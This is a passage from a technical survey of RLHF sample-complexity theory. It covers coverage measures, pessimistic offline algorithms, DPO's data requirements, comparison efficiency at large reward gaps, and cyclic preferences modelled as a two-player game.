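Suppose a response can have two good features, each adding 0.5 to the reward. Response A has the first feature, B has the second, and AB has both, so their rewards are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The original model produces A 49.5% of the time, B 49.5% and AB 1%. At $\eta=10$, the optimal policy produces AB 60% of the time.

*All-policy coverage* is the largest ratio $\pi/\pi_0$ over every policy in the class. In the example, a policy that always gives AB has a ratio of 100. *Single-policy coverage* is the largest ratio for the optimal policy alone, $\pi^*/\pi_0$. This is the coefficient $C$, which also determines how many samples rejection sampling needs. It is at most $e^\eta$ for rewards between 0 and 1, and it is 60 in the example.

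Coverage within a *KL ball* falls between these two definitions. It is the largest ratio among policies whose KL divergence from $\pi_0$ is at most some radius. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses it to analyse RLHF. In the example, the largest ratio is 8 for a radius of 0.1 and 36 for a radius of 1.

The fourth measure is $D^2$ from the two-stage method, which allows for what labels for one response reveal about others. For a single response, it is

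$$D^2(x,a)=\sup_{g,h}\frac{\big(g(x,a)-h(x,a)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim d_0,\,a'\sim\pi_0}\big[(g(x',a')-h(x',a'))^2\big]},$$

where $g$ and $h$ range over the candidates. The two-stage method needs the largest value of $D^2$ over all responses. The single-policy version, written $D_*^2$ below, is the average of $D^2(x,a)$ over the responses of $\pi^*$.

| Measure | Value in the example |
|---|---|
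| Largest ratio, any policy | 100 |
| Largest ratio, policies within KL 0.1 of π0 | 8 |
| Largest ratio, policies within KL 1 of π0 | 36 |
| Largest ratio, optimal policy ($C$) | 60 |
| $D^2$, worst response, numerical ratings | 3.9 |
| $D_*^2$, numerical ratings | 3.1 |
| $D_*^2$, comparisons | 60 |

With ratings, $D_*^2$ is small because the learner can estimate what each feature is worth from A and B, and the reward of AB is the sum. This example is adapted from *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to show that $D_*^2$ can be far below $C$. $D_*^2$ can also be larger than $C$. With $S$ prompts, $A$ responses per prompt and no connection between their rewards, it can reach about $SAC$, because the learner has to estimate every reward separately.

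Comparisons remove the advantage in this example. Comparing A with B reveals only the difference in value between the two features, which is no help in predicting how much better it is to have both. The learner has to wait for comparisons that include AB. The version of $D^2$ for comparisons first subtracts the average disagreement between $g$ and $h$ over $\pi_0$'s responses to the prompt, and then divides by a variance instead of a mean square. (The printed definition allows a different constant for every response, which would make the measure zero. The proof needs one constant per prompt.)

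### Why a small KL can hide a large ratio

KL divergence averages the log-ratio over the new policy's responses, so a response with a huge ratio contributes little if the new policy seldom gives it. Suppose a policy gives some text once in 1,000 answers, while $\pi_0$ would give it once in a trillion. The ratio is a billion, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02. Song and colleagues point out that, in general, a policy with KL divergence $\kappa$ that gives a response with probability $p$ can have a ratio of order $e^{\kappa/p}$ on that response.

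The KL divergence is an average log ratio, which cannot exceed the maximum log ratio, so the largest ratio is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$. When Song and colleagues used DPO to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, its KL divergence from the original model was about 45. Some response therefore had a ratio of at least $e^{45}$, or about $3\times10^{19}$. Any bound that multiplies the error by the largest ratio is too large to be useful at that KL divergence.

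The KL-ball condition can also be as strong as all-policy coverage if the radius is large enough. Song and colleagues' RLHF theorem uses a radius of $2\eta R'$, where $R'$ bounds the size of the learned rewards. With $R'=1$ and $\eta=10$, the radius is 20. In the small example, even the policy that always gives AB has a KL divergence of only 4.6, so the ball contains every policy and the two conditions are the same.

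### Subtracting the uncertainty

The algorithm of Zhao, Ji and their co-authors, KL-PCB (for "pessimistic contextual bandits"), needs only single-policy coverage. In the version for numerical ratings it has three steps:

1. Fit a reward $\bar g$ to the $n$ ratings by least squares.
2. Subtract $\Gamma(x,a)=\beta D(x,a)$ from the estimate for each response, where $\beta^2$ is about $\frac{128}{3n}\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$.
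3. Output the Gibbs policy of the lowered reward, $\hat g=\bar g-\Gamma$.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error of $\bar g$ is at most $\Gamma$ on every response, so $\hat g$ is never an overestimate. Offline GSHF had already subtracted this kind of penalty for linear rewards, with a $1/\varepsilon^2$ guarantee, and the improvement over that guarantee comes from the proof.

The squared-error lemma bounds the loss by $\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\gamma}[\Delta^2]$, where $\Delta=\hat g-r^*$ and $\pi_\gamma$ is a policy partway between $\pi^*$ (at $\gamma=0$) and the output $\hat\pi$ (at $\gamma=1$). In the KL-UCB proof, optimism kept the covariance of $\Delta$ and $\Delta^2$ from being negative, so the average was largest under the learner's own policy. Here $\Delta$ is never positive, so the covariance has the opposite sign and the average is largest at $\gamma=0$, under the optimal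 policy. Since $|\Delta|$ is at most $2\Gamma$,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Delta^2]\;\le\;4\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Gamma^2]\;=\;4\eta\beta^2D_*^2.$$

The last quantity is of order $\eta D_*^2\log N/n$, so the learner needs about $\eta D_*^2\log N/\varepsilon$ ratings.

When the data are comparisons, the algorithm fits the reward by maximum likelihood instead of least squares and uses the comparison version of $D^2$. The fitted reward is then a lower bound on the true reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Such a constant doesn't change the Gibbs policy, so the rest of the proof carries over. For rewards between 0 and 1, the number of comparisons needed is again of order $\eta D_*^2\log N/\varepsilon$.

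The constants are large. In the small example with $\log(2N/\delta)=10$, the guarantee improves on the loss from keeping $\pi_0$ only after about 620,000 ratings, even though $D_*^2$ is just 3.1.

Whether the learner needs the deduction depends on $\eta$. Without it, the greedy method of Wu and colleagues also has a $1/\varepsilon$ rate on offline comparisons, with a factor of $e^\eta$ in place of $D_*^2$. The factor $e^\eta$ is smaller than $D_*^2$ at $\eta=1$, but not in the example at $\eta=10$. When the penalty is very weak, omitting the deduction can lead to a poor policy. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) describes a choice between one common option that succeeds 75% of the time and thousands of rare ones that succeed half the time. There are about as many rare options as observations of this choice, so most of them appear in the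 data once or not at all. Many of those seen once happened to succeed, so their estimated success rate is 100%, and the Gibbs policy of the plain estimate gives them at least half of its probability. If success is worth 1, the learner loses at least 0.09 on average when $\eta$ is at least 40 and at least four times the logarithm of the number of rare options. The pessimistic estimator avoids this error by lowering the estimates of options seen once.

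### Why coverage multiplies the number of labels

An offline learner cannot collect responses from a better policy, as the two-stage method does, so coverage multiplies the number of labels instead of adding to it. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for small $\varepsilon$, any offline algorithm needs of order at least

$$\min\Big\{\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon},\;\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\Big\}\,C\log N$$

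ratings on some problem with single-policy coverage at most $C$. The theorem requires $\eta>4\log2$ and $2<C\le e^{\eta/4}$.

The hard problem adapts the earlier one with $S$ prompts and two responses each, one of which has reward $0.5+g$ or $0.5-g$. The original model now gives this uncertain response with probability only $1/C$. The common response has reward $0.5-\frac1\eta\log(C-1)$, which exactly offsets its higher probability under the original model, so $\pi^*$ gives each response about half the time. For example, when $\eta=10$ and $C=12$, the common response has reward 0.26.

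Only one label in $C$ concerns the rare response, so learning its reward for most prompts takes about $SC/g^2$ labels instead of $S/g^2$. The rest of the earlier calculation stays the same, and $C$ multiplies the whole expression because rarity slows learning at every level of accuracy. With comparisons, the same construction also gives $\eta C\log N/\varepsilon$ for small $\varepsilon$.

The upper bound contains $D_*^2$ and the lower bound contains $C$, so they do not match exactly. The lower bound also does not apply to every problem with a large $C$. In the small example with ratings, the learner can use the shared features to do much better than $C=60$ suggests.

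### Unrelated responses and random environments

For $S$ prompts with $A$ unrelated responses each, *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* closes this gap up to logarithms. A version of KL-PCB that calculates a separate deduction from the number of ratings of each response has a loss of order

$$\frac{\eta SAC}{n}\;\text{ if }\eta\le\sqrt{\frac{n}{SAC}},\qquad\sqrt{\frac{SAC}{n}}\;\text{ if }\eta\ge\sqrt{\frac{n}{SAC}},$$

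and no algorithm can do substantially better over all problems with coverage $C$. With the values of the small example ($S=1$, $A=3$, $C=60$, $\eta=10$), the faster rate starts after about 18,000 ratings.

The factor $A$ in the weak-penalty rate is surprising, because the corresponding rate for reward maximisation, $\sqrt{SC/n}$, does not have it. The difference arises when several responses tie for best. Suppose that $\pi_0$ is uniform over 300 responses, and 100 of them are equally good and better than the rest. A reward maximiser may always give the same one of the 100, which is 300 times its probability under $\pi_0$, so $C$ can be 300. Even a very weak KL penalty makes the optimal policy spread evenly over all 100, so $C$ is only 3. The problem is equally hard in both cases, because the learner has to tell good responses from bad ones using $n/300$ ratings of each. Under the penalty,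 $C$ no longer reflects this difficulty, so $A$ has to appear separately.

Liu extends the offline theory to tasks with several steps and a random environment, such as a conversation in which the user's replies are unpredictable. Let $K$ be the number of combinations of state and action, and let $H$ be the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. When the data collection is fixed in advance, the necessary number of observations is of order

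$$K\,C\,H^3\min\Big\{\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon},\;\frac1{\varepsilon^2}\Big\},$$

where $C$ now compares how often the optimal policy and the data visit each combination. A pessimistic algorithm matches this up to logarithms when $\eta\le1/(1.4H)$. Each step can earn a reward of up to 1, so this is a strong penalty. It keeps $\pi^*$ within a factor of about two of $\pi_0$ at every state.

Randomness also changes how well $\pi_0$ covers $\pi^*$. If the outcome of every action is certain and the number of steps is $H$, the total reward is at most $H$, and no sequence of actions can be more than $e^{\eta H}$ times as likely under $\pi^*$ as under $\pi_0$. This applies to the tokens of a single response. In a random environment, the optimal policy can favour a promising action, meet with bad luck, and then favour another promising action from the new state, so the ratios multiply without any limit.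 Liu proves that coverage nevertheless decays no faster than a power law. For any event $E$ in the course of the task,

$$P_{\pi_0}(E)\;\ge\;e^{-2.75\,\eta H}\,P_{\pi^*}(E)^{\,1+6\eta H}.$$

At $\eta H=0.1$, an event with probability 1/100 under $\pi^*$ has probability at least about 1/2,100 under $\pi_0$. When $\eta\le1/(1.4H)$, the bound is enough for learning from $\pi_0$'s data without a separate coverage assumption, but the number of observations then grows faster than $1/\varepsilon$. At the sample sizes in Liu's simulations, the bounds were still larger than the loss from keeping $\pi_0$.

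### Penalties that make coverage unnecessary

Under some penalties other than KL, the coverage coefficient disappears from the bound. With an $f$-divergence penalty, the loss from a small reward error is roughly

$$\frac\eta2\sum_a\frac{\pi_0(a)}{f''(w(a))}\,\Delta(a)^2,\qquad w(a)=\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_0(a)},$$

once a suitable constant has been removed from $\Delta$. Under KL, $1/f''(w)=w$, so each squared error counts in proportion to $\pi^*(a)$, and errors on responses that $\pi_0$ rarely gives can matter a great deal. If instead $f$ is *$\alpha$-strongly convex*, meaning that $f''$ is at least $\alpha$ everywhere, each squared error counts at most $\pi_0(a)/\alpha$. The sum is then at most $1/\alpha$ times the mean squared error under $\pi_0$, which is exactly what the data control.

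Zhao, Ji and their co-authors prove that about $\eta\log N/(\alpha\varepsilon)$ labels are enough for any such penalty, with either ratings or comparisons, and that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. The learner fits a reward and outputs the optimal policy for that reward, with no deduction. In their simulations of a linear problem with 100 responses and 20 features, worse coverage consistently increased the loss under KL but made almost no difference under the chi-squared penalty once there were enough samples, which agrees with the theory.

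The drawback is that the target policy changes. In the small example, with the penalty $f(w)=\frac12(w-1)^2$ and $\eta=10$, the optimal policy gives AB only 6% of the time and has an expected reward of 0.53, compared with 0.80 under KL. Matching the KL policy would require $\eta\approx119$. With rewards between 0 and 1, this penalty never lets the optimal policy raise a response's probability by more than a factor of $1+\eta$. A target with coverage $C$ therefore requires $\eta\ge C-1$. Since the number of labels is proportional to $\eta$, much of the dependence on coverage returns.

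Forward KL has the opposite problem, because its curvature vanishes as $w$ grows. Its optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\eta\,(\lambda-r(a))},$$

where the constant $\lambda$ is above the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example it gives AB 80% of the time. The covariance argument for KL-PCB breaks down here, because the average error along the path from $\pi^*$ to $\hat\pi$ can rise or fall even when the estimate is never too high. In their 2026 paper on forward KL, Zhao and colleagues instead show that twice the loss is at most the loss itself plus a term quadratic in the errors. Subtracting the loss from both sides gives

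$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le2\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[w\,\Delta^2\big],$$

where $J$ now includes the forward-KL penalty. The extra $w$ makes the number of ratings grow like $\eta C D_*^2\log N/\varepsilon$, or like $\eta C^2SA/\varepsilon$ for unrelated responses. The matching lower bound, $\eta SA/\varepsilon$, uses a uniform $\pi_0$, so nobody knows whether the square of $C$ is necessary.

All of these results judge a policy by the penalised objective it was trained on. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and Xie, 2024) instead judges policies by their true reward, because it studies *overoptimisation*, in which a policy exploits errors in what it has learned and gets worse by people's real preferences. Its algorithm, $\chi^2$-preference optimisation, changes one line of DPO to penalise the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of $(w-1)^2$ over $\pi_0$'s responses.

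This divergence measures how wrong the reward estimate could be on a policy's own responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\Delta|\;\le\;\sqrt{\big(1+\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)\big)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\Delta^2]},$$

so penalising it has much the same effect as subtracting an uncertainty. For the policy that gives a one-in-a-trillion text once in 1,000 answers, the KL divergence is 0.02 and the chi-squared divergence is about a million. Huang and colleagues prove that KL is too weak to prevent overoptimisation and that their method needs only single-policy coverage. Coverage thus remains a requirement when true reward is the measure of success, even with a strongly convex penalty.

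### What DPO needs from its data

DPO never fits a separate reward, and Song and colleagues show that this makes it more dependent on coverage. Its loss constrains the policy only on responses in the data. Suppose $\pi_0$ gives two responses and never a third. Even if DPO's implied reward is very accurate on the first two, it can be slightly too low on both, so that their probabilities add up to less than 1. At $\eta=10$, an error of 0.01 on each leaves 9.5% of the probability for the third response, which nobody has judged. The KL divergence from $\pi_0$ is then infinite, and $J$ is minus infinity.

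In this sense DPO needs all-policy coverage. If $\pi_0$ gives any response zero probability, a policy can fit the data almost perfectly and still have an arbitrarily bad objective value. If every ratio is at most $C_{\text{all}}$, the loss is at most of order $C_{\text{all}}$ times the root mean squared error of the implied reward. The two-stage method uses a bounded reward model and an exact Gibbs policy, so it cannot leave the support of $\pi_0$. Song and colleagues give a similar bound for this method, with the KL-ball coefficient in place of $C_{\text{all}}$.

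Real language models give every text some probability, so the infinite loss does not occur in practice. If $\pi_0$ gave the third response once in a trillion draws, that response would add only about 0.24 to the penalty, but $C_{\text{all}}$ would be at least a trillion, so DPO would have no useful guarantee. The third response is not necessarily bad. DPO training often lowers the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected response, so other responses must become more likely. Song and colleagues show that these can be better responses if the model's features generalise correctly from the data, but that without such shared structure DPO can raise the probability of poor ones.

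They also tested a partial remedy, HyPO, which adds a KL penalty calculated on responses that the current model writes during training. These responses need no labels. On the summarisation task, GPT-4 served as the judge:

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 45 |
| | HyPO | 46.4% | 27 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69 |
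| | HyPO | 50.5% | 49 |

HyPO stayed closer to the original model and won more often, though its win rates were below published results for PPO. The "online data" in the paper's title are unlabelled responses, which limit how far the model drifts from the original but cannot correct errors in its estimate of which responses people prefer.

New comparisons collected during training can fill gaps in the fixed dataset. In the small example, when both responses come from $\pi_0$, only about 2% of pairs compare AB with another response, so 10,000 comparisons contain about 200 useful ones. Once the learner's policy produces AB 60% of the time, pairing its response with one from $\pi_0$ gives a useful comparison 60% of the time, so about 330 comparisons provide as much information about AB as the 10,000 above. New comparisons also correct overestimates, because the policy keeps producing responses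 whose reward is overestimated and people keep comparing them with better ones. The gain is largest when training has moved the policy far from the old data, as in Ziegler et al.'s summarisation experiments.

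## How many comparisons are needed when rewards are far apart

In the small example, we counted every comparison between AB and another response as equally useful. That is nearly right when rewards lie between 0 and 1. But when one response almost always wins, each label adds very little information about the size of the reward difference, and the number of comparisons a learner needs can grow exponentially with the range of rewards. A learner that chooses its pairs well can avoid much of this growth.

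### The flat part of the logistic curve

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference $z$ affects the labels only through the winning probability $\sigma(z)$. The slope of this curve is

$$\sigma'(z)=\sigma(z)\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)=\frac{1}{2+e^{z}+e^{-z}},$$

which is 1/4 at $z=0$ and falls roughly like $e^{-z}$. After $n$ comparisons of the same pair, the estimated difference has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n\,\sigma'(z)}$.

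| Reward difference | Better response wins | Inverse slope | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 510 |
| 3 | 95% | 22 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,028 | 2.2 million |

At a reward difference of 10, the worse response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, and the learner has to estimate the difference from these rare wins. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) gives nearly the same number, 22,028, to show how large the inverse slope can become.

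The comparison counts for GSHF contain the factor $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the slope at a difference of $B$. This factor is about 26 at $B=1$ and 22,600 at $B=5$, but these values may be too low. Xiong and colleagues use $B$ to limit the length of the weight vector. Two feature vectors of length 1 can be 2 apart, so candidate rewards can differ by up to $2B$. With the slope at $2B$, the factor for $B=5$ would be about 485 million.

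The square appears because the proof assumes both the smallest possible slope and the largest possible noise in the labels. A comparison with a nearly certain outcome has little noise, since the variance of its label equals the slope $\sigma'(z)$. Accounting for this lower noise leaves one factor of the inverse slope, as in the table. The factor $e^B$ in the two-stage method of Zhao and colleagues has this size, about 148 at $B=5$.

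Xiong and colleagues also assume that the true reward lies between 0 and 1, as many of the logarithmic bounds do. This assumption caps every preference at 73% and keeps the inverse slope below 5.1, so the exponential looks like a harmless constant. But if people pick the correct answer to a question over a wrong one 99% of the time, the rewards differ by 4.6, and at 99.9% they differ by 6.9. Dividing all rewards by 10 would not help, because the labels would then follow a logistic curve ten times as steep. (The factor $e^{2\eta}$ in the greedy bound of Wang and colleagues is a separate exponential, which comes from ratios between policies.)

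### Comparing good responses with each other

Suppose three responses have rewards 0, 8 and 10. The learner can estimate the difference of 2 between the better two with a standard error of 1 from about 10 direct comparisons. If it instead compares each of those two with the worst response, it has to distinguish a winning probability of 99.97% from one of 99.995%, which takes about 50,000 comparisons for the same standard error.

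Li and Yan turn this example into a lower bound for schemes like XPO, which draw the second response from $\pi_0$. In their version the rewards are 0, $R-2$ and $R$, and $\pi_0$ gives each of the two better responses probability $1/\kappa$. For $\eta\ge1$ and $4\le\kappa\le e^{\eta R}$, with probability at least 1/64, the learner falls short by at least 0.01 in every round from the second up to round $\min\{\kappa,\,e^R/2\}$. This holds whatever weight the learner puts on optimism.

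With $R=10$ and $\kappa=10{,}000$, the stall lasts 10,000 rounds. The real loss can be far greater than 0.01. As long as both better responses win every comparison, the learner assigns them the same reward and chooses between them evenly, for a loss of about 0.93 per round at $\eta=10$. The stall is limited to $\kappa$ rounds because by then $\pi_0$ has probably written one of the better responses itself. If $\kappa$ is 100, the bound guarantees a stall of only 100 rounds, so the bound matters mainly when the original model rarely writes a good response.

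VPO's stall is a different problem, because VPO hardly ever draws the good response and would stall even if the labels had no noise.

Li and Yan's own algorithm modifies the optimistic approach by drawing one response from the current policy and the other from the previous policy, and by measuring predicted improvement against the current policy instead of a fixed one. As the policy improves, both responses improve and their rewards move closer together. Once successive policies produce each of the two better responses half the time, half of all pairs compare them directly, so about 20 rounds provide the 10 comparisons needed above.

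Li and Yan bound the regularised regret of this algorithm for a single prompt with $K$ unrelated responses. Their rate is $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$. The abstract calls $\beta$ a hyperparameter, but it is the weight of the KL penalty, $1/\eta$ in the convention used here, so changing it changes the objective. In terms of $\eta$, the bound is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)\lesssim\Big(\tau+\kappa^{1/\eta}\,T^{\frac{\eta+1}{2\eta+1}}\Big)\times\text{a polynomial in }K,\,R\text{ and }\log T.$$

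The exponent of $T$ is 0.52 at $\eta=10$, 0.67 at $\eta=1$ and 0.92 at $\eta=0.1$, so a stronger penalty worsens the rate. In the logarithmic bounds, by contrast, a stronger penalty reduces regret.

The constants $\kappa$ and $\tau$ describe how well $\pi_0$ agrees with people. Whenever people prefer one response to another by odds of at least $\tau$, $\pi_0$ must give the preferred one at least $1/\kappa$ times as often as the other. The bound includes a factor of $\kappa^{1/\eta}$, although Li and Yan describe it as polynomial in all parameters. If $\kappa=100$, this factor is about 1.6 at $\eta=10$ and $10^{20}$ at $\eta=0.1$.

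Without a penalty, the bound becomes $(K^{3/2}R^{3/2}+K^2R)\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. It has the standard square-root rate and depends polynomially on the reward range, but it applies only to one prompt and a fixed list of responses.

### A ladder of opponents

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that an online algorithm for RLHF can avoid exponential scaling with the reward range, which Xie and colleagues had left as an open question. The algorithm, SE-POPO, first learns to win comparisons against a fixed opponent and then replaces that opponent with a better one.

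*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) shows that, relative to the best response, a response's shortfall in winning probability is at least its shortfall in reward times the smallest slope of the logistic curve. For rewards up to 10 apart, that slope is 1/22,028. The factor can be improved to about 1/20, because the curve is concave for positive differences and so lies above the straight line joining its values at 0 and 10. When the opponent is the best response, the reward shortfall is therefore at most the shortfall in winning probability times a factor proportional to the range of rewards.

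Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for imperfect opponents. If a response is at most 1 better than the opponent's, its reward shortfall is at most $20R$ times its shortfall in winning probability, where $R$ is the range of rewards. The remaining problem is to find an opponent good enough to meet this condition, which SE-POPO does in stages:

1. Fix an opponent policy, starting with $\pi_0$.
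2. For many rounds, have people compare a response from the current policy with one from the opponent. After each label, refit the reward by maximum likelihood plus a bonus for reward functions whose Gibbs policy would win more often against the opponent.
3. Make the result the new opponent, and repeat for about $R$ stages.

Suppose the first opponent's response has a reward 10 below that of the best response. Each stage finds a response whose winning probability is within one percentage point of the best one's, and that response becomes the next opponent. The reward shortfall is then at most 5.4 after the first stage, 1.2 after the second and 0.06 after the third. Estimating a winning probability with a standard error of one percentage point takes at most 2,500 comparisons. Estimating a reward difference of 10 with a standard error of 0.06 would take about 6 million comparisons if the original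 opponent were used throughout.

The theorem gives a total of order $dR^7\log N/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons when the winning probability is linear in $d$ features, and an appendix extends the result to more general classes. The guarantee concerns true reward without a penalty, and it requires $\eta$ to grow faster than the square root of the number of rounds in each stage, so the penalty vanishes. It covers only the final policy, so the learner can still give poor responses during the early stages.

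The factor $R^7$ avoids exponential growth, but it is larger than $e^R$ at moderate values of $R$. At $R=10$, $R^7$ is 10 million and $e^R$ is about 22,000. $R^7$ becomes smaller than $e^R$ only when $R$ exceeds about 21.5, where the worst response would beat the best about once in two billion comparisons. It becomes smaller than $e^{2R}$, which is roughly how $1/\gamma^2$ grows, at about $R=6.5$. The powers in the theorem may be loose, and the staged choice of opponents could be useful at much smaller reward ranges than the formula suggests.

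Chen and colleagues tested how the choice of opponent affects training, using iterative DPO on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and a reward model in place of human judges. When both responses came from the current model, average reward rose from −3.35 after the second iteration to −0.02 after the third. When the second response came from the original model, it rose only from −4.09 to −2.63. (The printed ablation table swaps the two third-iteration rewards, as the main results and discussion show.) The final win rates against the original model were much closer, at 91.2% and 89.4%, because a win rate against a weak opponent is a poor measure of how much reward a strong model earns.

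The complete algorithms differed less. On held-out prompts, iterative DPO had a win rate of 72.4%, XPO 73.0% and SE-POPO 73.3%. SE-POPO used a simplified bonus in this test because generating new responses for the full bonus was too slow.

### Counting both responses

In September 2026, *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) moved the exponential out of the main term of the regret bound for general reward classes. The papers study reward maximisation without a KL penalty and count the shortfalls of both responses as regret.

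Counting both responses in the regret helps the proof. If the two shortfalls add up to at most 0.5, the rewards differ by at most 0.5, and the slope of the logistic curve is at least 0.235, close to its maximum. A learner with low regret therefore also collects informative labels. If only the first response counted, that response could be optimal in every round while a poor second response made every comparison one-sided.

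Ben Yahmed and colleagues choose the pair of responses that maximises the sum of the two estimated rewards plus an uncertainty bonus. The bonus is the largest disagreement about the pair's reward difference among reward functions that still fit the data. It is zero when the two responses are the same, so the learner is less likely to compare a response with itself before it has learned enough. Zhang and colleagues choose the first response greedily and use optimism only for the second.

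For linear rewards with $d$ features and range $R$, the bounds are of order

$$d\sqrt T+\frac{d^3}{\sigma'(R)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad d\sqrt{RT}+\frac{d^2R^2}{\sigma'(R)^2},$$

respectively, up to logarithms. Earlier bounds for linear rewards multiplied $d\sqrt T$ by the inverse slope. Here the inverse slope appears only in a separate term that does not grow with $\sqrt T$. This term accounts for the rounds in which the learner has not yet found good responses and has to learn from one-sided comparisons.

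The separate term can still be the larger one for a long time. With $R=10$ and $d=10$, it is about 22 million in the bound of Ben Yahmed and colleagues, and the $\sqrt T$ term does not reach that size until roughly a trillion rounds. They conclude that preferences can be as statistically efficient as direct reward observations, which is true of the leading $\sqrt T$ term. In their simulations, with 30 options and 2,000 rounds, their algorithm had lower regret than the methods they compared it with, so the bound may greatly overstate regret in the early rounds.

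Asking for yes-or-no ratings as well as comparisons can also help. *Best Arm Identification in Generalized Linear Bandits via Hybrid Feedback* (2026) combines the two, both of which follow a logistic curve. If three responses have scores of 5, 4 and 4, people approve of them 99.3%, 98.2% and 98.2% of the time, so ratings barely distinguish them, but the best response wins 73% of direct comparisons with either of the others. In another of the paper's examples, where the best response is far ahead, ratings are more informative than comparisons.

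### What the penalty changes

The logarithmic bounds for comparisons under a KL penalty still contain a factor exponential in the reward range. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) allows a broader preference model, but its bound for an algorithm that explores first and then commits to a policy also contains the inverse slope. Li and Yan's bound avoids the exponential factor but grows much faster with $T$.

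Which bound is better depends on how one-sided the preferences are. At $\eta=10$ and a million rounds, $T^{0.52}$ is about 1,390. Ignoring other factors, $e^R\log T$ is about 38 at $R=1$ and 300,000 at $R=10$. The two are equal near $R=4.6$, where the best response beats the worst 99% of the time.

Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential always requires a slower rate in $T$. An example with one prompt and two responses shows they are right for strong penalties. Suppose $\pi_0$ gives the two responses equally often and their rewards differ by either $R$ or $R-1$, with $R=\log T$. Even if people compare the responses in every round, the worse one wins only about once in $T$ rounds when the difference is $R$, and about 2.7 times when it is $R-1$. The learner cannot reliably tell the two cases apart, so in at least one of them its estimate of the difference is often wrong by 1/2 or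 more.

By the variance formula, an error of this size costs at least about $\frac{\eta}{8}\sigma'(\eta R)$ per round. Since $\sigma'(\eta R)\ge\frac14e^{-\eta R}=\frac14T^{-\eta}$, the total for some constant $c>0$ is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)\ge c\,\eta\,T^{1-\eta}.$$

A factor polynomial in $R$ is only polynomial in $\log T$ here, so it cannot explain this growth. Therefore, when $\eta$ is below 1, no algorithm can have regularised regret that is logarithmic in $T$ and polynomial in the reward range. At $\eta=0.1$, the lower bound grows like $T^{0.9}$, close to Li and Yan's upper bound of $T^{0.92}$.

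The example creates no such obstacle when $\eta$ is 1 or more, because the optimal policy then gives the worse response so rarely that a mistake about the exact difference adds very little regret. Nobody has proved or ruled out a bound with both properties for this range of $\eta$. InstructGPT's $\eta$ of 50 to 100 would be well inside this range, subject to the earlier caveat about the scale of its rewards.

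## Preferences that no reward function explains

Almost all the bounds so far assume that a single reward function explains people's choices. Suppose three people judge responses A, B and C to the same prompt. One ranks them A, B, C from best to worst, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so if one of them is picked at random to label each comparison, the label matches the majority with probability 2/3. Each person's ranking is consistent, but a reward function that explained these labels would need $r(A)>r(B)>r(C)>r(A)$, which is impossible.

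Maximum likelihood still returns a reward estimate, but the estimate depends on which pairs the data contain. If all three pairs appear equally often, the estimated rewards are equal and the best policy under them is $\pi_0$. If the data never compare A with C, the estimated reward of A exceeds that of C by $2\log2\approx1.39$, which predicts that A beats C 80% of the time. A actually beats C 33% of the time, and more labels on the other two pairs do not correct the error.

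In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that people's choices can be cyclic, and argue that cycles are especially likely when labels combine the views of different groups. They also trained two judges from the same Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. One scored each response separately, as a reward model does, and the other read both responses together. The judge that read both together picked the better response in 94.8% of reasoning comparisons, against 87.8% for the other, and the two were within two percentage points on chat and safety. The gain on reasoning need not come from cycles, since reading two solutions side by side may make mistakes easier to spot.

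### A game between two policies

Even without a reward, we can ask how often one policy's responses beat another's. Let $P^*(a,a')$ be the probability that people prefer $a$ to $a'$, and let $P^*(\pi,\pi')$ be its average over responses from two policies. For one prompt, Ye and colleagues define the game

$$J(\pi^1,\pi^2)=P^*(\pi^1,\pi^2)-\tfrac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi^1\|\pi_0)+\tfrac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi^2\|\pi_0).$$

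One player chooses $\pi^1$ to raise $J$ and the other chooses $\pi^2$ to lower it, so both pay for moving away from $\pi_0$. A policy that faces itself scores exactly 1/2. The game has a unique Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither player can improve on alone, and both players use the same policy $\pi^*$. Against any opponent $\pi'$,

$$P^*(\pi^*,\pi')\;\ge\;\tfrac12+\tfrac1\eta\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_0)\big).$$

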